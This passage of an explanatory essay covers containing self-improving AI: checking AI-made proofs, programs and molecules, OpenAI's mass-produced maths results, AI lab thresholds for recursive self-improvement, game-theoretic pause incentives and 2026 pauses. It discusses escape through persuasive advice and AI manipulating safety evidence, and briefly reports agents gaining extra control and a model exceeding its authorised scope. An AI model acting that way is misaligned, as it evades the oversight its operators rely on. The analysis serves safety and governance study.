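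*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines open-endedness in a way that makes the conflict look less severe. Under its definition, a system is open-ended to an observer if its products are both novel and learnable, where learnable means that studying the earlier products helps the observer predict the later ones. Random noise is novel but not learnable, so it doesn't count. A system is therefore open-ended to people only if its products stay within their understanding. That is a sensible aim, but the definition doesn't make a system's products understandable. In 2025, Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues took a position closer to the 2020 paper's, arguing that open-ended systems are inherently hard to predict and keep aligned.

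The conflict is sharpest over ideas with no proven use. Cao and Yang recommend that AI systems keep some apparently useless concepts, as human science does, until somebody finds a problem they help solve. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive did this on a small scale by keeping agents that scored worse than their parents. A cautious operator would rather discard anything that hasn't passed a test. But an unproven idea does little harm while it stays inside the container, so operators could allow a loose search inside and apply strict checks at the exit. How loose the search can be then depends on how good those checks are.

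### What people can check without trusting the inventor

If people suspect a system is misleading them, they need checks whose results don't depend on who made the invention. Such checks are much easier to find for some inventions than for others.

| Invention | Who or what checks it | Cost of checking | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker, and a person who reads the theorem | Low once the formal version exists | Whether the theorem is new or important |
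| Algorithm | A proof or calculation, then a timing test | Usually low | Whether a better one exists |
| Program | Tests, reviewers and sometimes a formal proof | Low for tests, high for a full proof | What it does with inputs nobody tried |
| Molecule | Laboratories, then patients in trials | High, and often years of waiting | Rare or slow effects |
| Strategic advice | People's judgement, then events | The cost of following the advice | What other advice would have achieved |

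Of all inventions, a formal proof requires the least trust in its inventor. It is a series of steps in a precise language, and a fairly small program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before.

Tests give much weaker evidence about a program. A program that takes a 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying a billion every second would take 585 years. If the inventor designed the program to misbehave on just one of them, ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it. A formal proof can cover every input, but somebody has to write down exactly what the program should and shouldn't do.

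A laboratory can test a molecule without trusting the AI that invented it, but a trial can miss rare harms. If a drug seriously harms none of the 3,000 people in a trial, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a million people then take the drug, it could seriously harm 1,000 of them.

Strategic advice is the hardest to check. Suppose a government asks a system how to negotiate a treaty. Officials can examine the reasoning, but they can't learn how good the advice is until they follow it, and they never see how the talks would have gone without it. Advice is also how the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment escapes. An operator who distrusts the system therefore has good reason to let proofs out more freely than advice.

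Even a perfect check leaves the system some power. If a thousand designs would pass, the system chooses which one people get. Operators can reduce this freedom by asking for something narrower, such as the cheapest design that passes, but they may have no way to tell whether the system found it.

### AlphaEvolve's multiplication method

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, produced an invention that was unusually easy to check. It uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. One task was to find a quicker way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method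 twice to 4×4 matrices, first to 2×2 blocks and then within each block, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

A computer can check AlphaEvolve's method by expanding the 48 products and confirming that they combine to give the right answer. Each of the two matrices has 16 entries, and so does the result, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations to check. This takes almost no time and doesn't depend on how AlphaEvolve found the method.

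People took longer to settle how new and useful AlphaEvolve's method was. Abraham Waksman had published a method in 1970 that needs only 46 multiplications, but it works only when the order of multiplication doesn't matter, as with ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve's method also works when every entry is itself a matrix, so programmers can apply it repeatedly to larger matrices. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices this way takes five rounds and about 255 million multiplications, compared with about 282 million for Strassen's method.

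AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1 and make ordinary calculations require more computation. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic converted it into a method that needs only fractions. They could do this because AlphaEvolve's output was an explicit formula that other people could study and improve.

The result was still modest for the theory of matrix multiplication. Theorists describe a method by its exponent, which determines how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. Strassen's method has an exponent of about 2.807, and applying AlphaEvolve's repeatedly gives about 2.792. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on how much AI has accelerated discovery, puts the record at 2.371339, set in 2024, and notes that people proved every step towards it. But the methods behind that record are too cumbersome for real computers,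 so a slightly better practical method may be more useful to a programmer.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Checking becomes a much bigger problem when inventions arrive in bulk. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

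About 42% of the main results (roughly 156) came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians don't have to trust the model's reasoning for these results, but they still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. Someone translating Goldbach's conjecture carelessly might write that every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers, instead of two primes. Lean would then accept a correct proof of something trivial. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

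This risk is small for one of the most striking results, which concerns the Riemann zeta function. The locations of this function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. The model's 199-page paper claims that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved any such bound below 1. The Lean version of the theorem is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematics library, so an expert can read it and see what the computer has checked. Leech and colleagues also report an independent replication of the check.

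OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, included a paper and a Lean proof, both released in September. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the two didn't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, so the computer had checked a different argument from the one mathematicians were reading. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A Lean proof can give people confidence in a theorem even if the accompanying explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation makes the proof harder to learn from.

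The manuscripts without Lean proofs need much more caution. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication and revised 14 more. The three withdrawals were due to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts are a small share of the 722, but one day was far too short to find every problem.

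Errors can spread because many of the results depend on one another. One manuscript claims that no method can tell, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same collection, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote about it. If each of the three proofs independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 73%.

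The share of published results that are wrong also depends on the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. To use invented numbers, suppose the model solved 335 problems and its own checks accepted a bad proof for 1% of the other 3,665. That would add about 37 false solutions, so one in ten of the 372 published results would be wrong, even though the checker rarely makes mistakes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model couldn't solve. He expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

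Human reviewers can't keep up at this rate. Peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American, while one of these results takes about three hours of computing to produce. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field. He thought only seven were relevant and found only one with a formal check.

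Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first. This seems right, because AI can also do much of the formalising. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The rest of the collection may be harder to formalise, especially in fields where Lean's library lacks the basic definitions. But in late November, Infobae still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42%.

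OpenAI handled its next results differently. In late October, it claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow the best methods for solving certain puzzles must be. It published the written proof and a Lean version. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists will check them, including two who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of modern physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists is withholding that 1,147-page proof until its members are convinced it is correct. Withholding the proof protects other researchers from what could be many errors, but leaves only a few people to look for them.

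### Who made the discovery

A proof checker can confirm that a result is correct, but not that it is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, it had found existing papers that the keeper of a well-known list of Erdős problems had missed. The search was useful, but GPT-5 hadn't invented the solutions. OpenAI published ten more results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

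In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. (Enzymes are molecules, mostly proteins, that speed up chemical reactions in living things.) The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude.

A laboratory can test whether an enzyme does what Claude predicted, but the result won't show where the idea came from. People would need a record of everything the system had received to trace that. If the Copenhagen group is right about what it shared, the case is weaker evidence that Claude can make discoveries by itself, though it could still be evidence that Claude is a useful collaborator.

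Two mathematicians who were working on the Navier–Stokes problem have similarly alleged that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Disputes like these make it hard to tell how much a contained system could invent. A system that mostly develops what people give it will need a steady supply of human ideas. A full record of a system's inputs would help settle who deserves credit and how much the system added.

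### Whether AI has accelerated discovery

Individual successes don't show whether discovery as a whole is faster, because people might have made the same discoveries soon afterwards. METR therefore looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery, counting any advance in public knowledge whether or not AI was responsible, and published its findings in August 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

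The clearest acceleration was in finding security flaws in software. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 flaws by early August, up from 6 in all of 2025, and METR counts 18 of the 39 as confirmed AI discoveries. Mathematics had probably accelerated somewhat. AI had helped to solve three problems from well-known lists in 2026, which METR calls weak evidence. New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. METR's note was written before the mathematical results of September and October, so its assessment of mathematics is probably out of date.

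METR found no clear change of pace in any of seven long-running measures of optimisation, even though AI had contributed to some of the records. Optimisation means making a known method faster or more efficient, and the measures included the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model.

This is surprising, since optimisations are among the easiest inventions to check. Anyone can run the new program and time it. So an easy and reliable check doesn't guarantee rapid progress, though it seems to help a great deal. METR suggests that people may have spent more on finding security flaws, that some problems may be harder for AI, or that the data may be poor. AI companies may also be keeping their best optimisations to themselves. That would fit METR's later finding that development at Anthropic had sped up, but outsiders can't confirm it.

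### Inventions that pass their checks

People can check a proof without taking it off the computer, but many physical inventions have to leave the container before anyone can test them. A laboratory has to make a new molecule to learn what it does, so the design gets out before anyone knows whether it is safe. If the system is to improve the design, it needs the test results, which also give it information about the outside world. If finding a good drug takes a thousand rounds of testing, the operators have to send designs out and results back in a thousand times.

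The laboratory can serve as a second container, with its own barriers and staff who decide which tests to run, but this would further lengthen the wait for experiments. An automated laboratory would be faster but would let the system act on the physical world. Operators could limit the laboratory to a fixed set of harmless materials and procedures, though this would also limit what the system could discover.

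An invention can also be dangerous even when it works as intended. Much of today's encryption relies on nobody knowing a fast way to split very large numbers into their prime factors on an ordinary computer. If a contained system found one, people could easily check its results by multiplying the factors back together, but criminals could also use the method to break that encryption.

*From AGI to ASI* mentions an AI project that has already found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. A list of these flaws would also help attackers until people installed the repairs. METR quotes figures showing that the number of flaws found grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, compared with the previous six months, while the number attackers are known to use grew by 10%. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public, however,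 so the gap seen so far may not last.

Operators can keep a dangerous invention inside the container, but this may only delay its release. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the cost of computing for a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a discovery that takes $1 million of computing today would take about $1,000 in five years. Others could then make the same discovery themselves. The delay is still valuable if people use it to prepare, for example by switching to encryption that doesn't depend on factoring.

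Some inventions also make AI development itself faster. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication that Google uses in training Gemini. In an announcement that METR quotes, Google DeepMind said this made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The operation must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Halving the training time would take around 69 separate gains of 1%, so this one was far from an intelligence explosion. But AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped speed up the training of their successors.

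OpenAI has reported a larger gain of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the training of a small model that helps a larger one generate text faster, and the improvements made text generation more than 15% more efficient. If OpenAI used the whole gain to run more AI researchers, it could run about 15% more of them on the same chips.

Inventions like these are easy to approve because they are easy to check and don't look dangerous. A faster calculation that gives the same answers passes any reasonable test of correctness. People then take it out of the container themselves and use it to train the next model, so it strengthens the self-improvement loop without anything having to escape. Reviewers can prevent this only if, before an invention is released, they also consider how it will affect the pace of AI development.

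## Deciding when to run the loop

Containment makes a self-improving system slower and less useful. For example, the stored web pages that OpenAI's models now train on go out of date, and every extra check delays the next version. Nobody would accept these drawbacks for a chess program that tunes its own play, so someone has to decide which loops need containment and which should not run at all.

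### Where routine development ends

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has a project on recursive self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell it apart from routine AI development, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can be part of a harmless one or a dangerous one. An engineer at one company might use Claude to fix a bug in training code. Another company might let Claude choose the experiments, train its successor and hand the work over to that successor overnight.

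A rule covering every use of AI in AI research would apply to nearly everything these companies do. But a rule that applied only once people were no longer involved would miss a loop in which someone still approves changes they can't follow. Conitzer compares that person to a judge deciding on bail after a computer program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, researchers will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI arguing for a more capable one.

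AI companies have mostly avoided this problem by defining thresholds in terms of results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has one for automated AI research. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, either of two findings is enough. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

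- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research, and at twice the rate it would otherwise expect.
- Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which multiplies effective computing power by 9. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. Making every researcher twice as productive might not double the rate, because twice as much research work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

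The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

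The speed test for "Critical" gives a late warning, because three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months' worth of progress before OpenAI could confirm that it had crossed the line. Anthropic's threshold is lower, and the company can act on what it expects, which gives people more time but leaves more to Anthropic's judgement.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic publishes its assessments in risk reports, and METR has reviewed two of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

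In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but outside review matters more when the company both sets the threshold and decides whether it has crossed it.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, alongside its finding that development had sped up about twofold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both conclusions can be true because an early warning should come before the danger is high.

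The disagreement was over a very small difference. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic publicly put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", but that METR got a figure of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. That is less than 2, but no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two.

Other assumptions change the result much more. Ord pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. He calculated a speed-up of only about 1.4 after allowing for that jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were just the one part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted, not the main reason for its conclusion.

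METR's Ajeya Cotra thought that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to a post that thezvi quotes. Anthropic soon agreed, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the documents for the company's share sale. An early filing warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, the company wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

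Crossing the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. The policy lists the company's plans, which include doing ambitious security research, keeping complete logs of its AI development and having AI systems check them for problems, and regularly testing Claude's alignment. Rodriguez reports that when Anthropic announced the crossing, it would only say that it was evaluating the implications.

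Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set the safeguards required at each level of capability, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It still recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, such as security that could stop the best-funded attackers and controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't bypass. But it commits to following them only when it is confident that its competitors are too.

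### Conitzer's game

Whether it makes sense to wait for competitors depends on how dangerous the loop is. Conitzer examines this with a game in which two parties, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gets a benefit worth 1, but each process started does expected damage *r* to both parties. This *r* is unrelated to the returns to research effort, and it can exceed 1. For example, a 10% chance of losing something worth 15 times the benefit gives an *r* of 1.5.

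If the damage from two processes adds up, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| **A waits** | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, starting gains A 1 and costs it *r*. A should therefore start if *r* is below 1 and wait if it is above 1. But A's process also costs B *r*, which A ignores. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is better than nothing only if *r* is below 1/2. Conitzer works through an example from each range:

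| Risk | Each party's best choice | Payoff to each if both start | Payoff to each if both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4 | Start | 1/2 | 0 |
| r = 3/4 | Start | −1/2 | 0 |
| r = 3/2 | Wait | −2 | 0 |

The middle case is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both parties start even though both would be better off if neither did, so an enforceable agreement would help them. At 3/2 they don't need one, because starting is a mistake even for a selfish party.

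However, the risks from the two processes might not be additive. Perhaps recursive self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no danger, so if both parties start, each gets 1 − r instead of 1 − 2r. At r = 3/2, A should wait if B waits, since 0 is better than −1/2. But if B starts, A should start too, because −1/2 is better than −3/2. Both waiting and both starting are therefore stable, although both starting is worse for everyone.

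Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. He thinks people could end up in the worse outcome out of habit, because they used to light tiny candles safely and kept lighting candles when only large ones were available. AI companies are similarly used to pushing ahead with less dangerous technology.

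He suspects the truth lies between these two extremes. Suppose the second process adds half as much damage as the first. If B starts, A gains 1 and loses *r*/2 by running its own process, so A should join unless *r* is above 2. "They will do it anyway" is therefore a good selfish reason to start only if a second process adds little danger, and it is never a reason to start first when *r* is above 1.

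Conitzer doesn't include containment, but it is easy to add, and it can leave both parties worse off even though it makes each process safer. Suppose that risks add up and *r* is 3/2, so both parties wait. Containment that halves the damage would reduce *r* to 3/4, and both would then start, leaving each with −1/2 instead of 0. Containment would have to remove more than two-thirds of the damage before both could gain by starting.

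Containment may also delay the benefits, which makes them worth less. If the benefit falls from 1 to 0.5, a party that has to use containment will start only if the remaining risk is below 0.5. But a party that can choose may simply skip containment. Suppose *r* is 0.6 without it and 0.2 with it. The payoffs for two parties that have both decided to start are then:

| | B uses containment | B doesn't |
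|---|---|---|
| **A uses containment** | 0.1, 0.1 | −0.3, 0.2 |
| **A doesn't** | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.2 |

Each party does better by skipping containment, whatever the other does, so each ends up with −0.2 instead of the 0.1 it would get if both used containment. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so developers have a reason to want a rule that binds their rivals as well as themselves.

The game assumes that a party gets nothing from its rival's inventions, although a cure could spread to everyone. If it did, both starting could be worthwhile at a higher *r*, but each party's own choice would be the same. The game also assumes that the parties agree on *r*, whereas in reality one might think it is 1/4 and the other 3/2. Conitzer thinks nobody understands the risks well enough to estimate *r*. He also concedes that there may be no single moment when a company presses a button, though people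 could create one by defining a clear red line.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers held back some of their work in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI put a two-week pause on training that prepared its latest models for deployment and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The September breach led to the pause that ended on 1 October. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

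A training pause delays the next model, though OpenAI's pauses are now over. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers, but the company's researchers may still be able to use it to build the next one.

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July and said in August that it had paused some riskier training environments for several weeks. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

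It is easy to support a slowdown until someone has to go first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October filing as promising to host embedded outside evaluators but making the rest of Amodei's plan depend on the industry. He also thinks recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A party in Conitzer's Prisoner's Dilemma would reason the same way.

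Anthropic then went a little further on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay.

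Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It has also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is checking whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because only a few months often separate the leading US companies.

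He also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, although he recommends 60 to 90 days. If training takes three months, 14 days makes each round only about 16% longer, and researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. But the wait matters more as the loop speeds up. If training took only a week, the wait would triple the length of each round. Even if training took no time, Anthropic could complete at most 26 rounds a year, or four with a 90-day wait.

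This rule is a sensible safeguard against the runaway Ord describes, because it sets a minimum generation time. Its main weakness is that it covers only new frontier models. A company could still make rapid progress by improving the tools and instructions around an existing model, unless the rule counts a large enough improvement of that kind as a new model.

Other proposals would require developers to show that a model is safe before they train it. A *safety case* is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI has proposed that developers make safety cases covering containment before large training runs. Amodei wants a law that requires companies to assess the risks before training or internal deployment and lets regulators block either one.

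The breaches of 2026 happened during training and testing, so a check before public release would have come too late. But a safety case made before training has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer could state in the case how capable it assumes the model will become, and would then have to stop training and make a new case if the model exceeded that level.

Anthropic suggests in its policy that third parties should decide which safety arguments are adequate. It warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind these arguments, and could manipulate the evidence. Reviewers would therefore need some tests that the developer's own AI didn't design or run.

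### Four proposals

Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to see what is happening inside AI companies and slow it down. Companies would report the figures that Cunningham and colleagues asked for, along with how they decide to give AI systems more responsibility. Independent inspectors might work inside the companies, as they do at US nuclear plants. Governments could also limit how much capabilities increase in a given period, require some automated research to run on computers with no outside connection, and prepare ways to pause particular jobs in data centres.

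They want to start now because an intelligence explosion could outpace normal lawmaking, and existing reporting rules don't adequately cover how companies use AI internally. The main difficulty is that these powers could themselves do harm. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow down every company except one it favours. Detailed reports could also show other developers how to go faster, which is one reason Anthropic redacted METR's evidence.

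Luuk would restrict what AI systems can do and know, and worry less about how intelligent they are. He describes a system's impact with three scores between 0 and 1, for intelligence (I), relevant knowledge (K) and control (C), which is the set of actions the system can take:

*impact = IKC + KC + C*

The first term covers new discoveries, the second covers following known procedures, and the third covers acting without much understanding. With all three scores at 1, the impact is 3. Halving intelligence reduces it to 2.5, halving knowledge reduces it to 2, and halving control reduces it to 1.5. If control is zero, the impact is zero, however intelligent the system is.

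This supports giving a system only the permissions it needs, keeping dangerous information from it and requiring approval for important actions. These measures also work for less advanced AI, and they let people keep the benefits of a clever system. But control ranks first because Luuk put it in every term of his formula, so the formula can't prove that control matters most. It also doesn't show how a system might use its intelligence to get more control, as OpenAI's agents did in July, though he discusses this separately.

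The approach is weakest for self-improvement. AI research is mostly digital, as Luuk accepts, so a system can do a lot of it with few physical permissions. The system also needs to know a great deal about AI. Withholding that knowledge would slow the loop, but it would also make the system less useful as a researcher. Luuk proposes to deliberately "put physics in the loop", so that important steps have to wait for something in the physical world.

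Another option is not to build such systems, at least for now. The working group that Conitzer joined in October tried to list the conditions under which building them would make sense. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing security flaws to ensuring that AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

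Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. The AI might be a much stronger version of today's, confined mostly to computers. It might run factories and robots but still reason in ways people could follow. Or it might understand the world so differently that asking for people's views would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. He wants more clarity about these possibilities before anyone runs the loop. Some developers hope AI could do the safety research instead, but he calls relying on this a "Hail Mary" approach.

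Waiting is a reasonable response to a risk that nobody can estimate, but it is hard to enforce. Every capable developer would have to wait, and each would want proof that the others were doing so. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre much more easily than they can tell what researchers use them for. Developers are also automating research gradually, so they might disagree about whether someone had already broken an agreement to wait.

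The case for proceeding is that people would also die because of a delay. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. About 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If faster AI could prevent all those deaths a year sooner, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths. Counting only the lives of people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the reduction would only need to exceed 0.075 points.

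People who think the risk is negligible, or that a delay wouldn't reduce it, can therefore make a strong case for going ahead. But for anyone who thinks a year of safety work could lower a serious risk by even one percentage point, the same numbers favour waiting.

The benefits may also arrive more slowly than the dangers. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. If developers delayed the loop, scientists could still use today's models to look for drugs and proofs.
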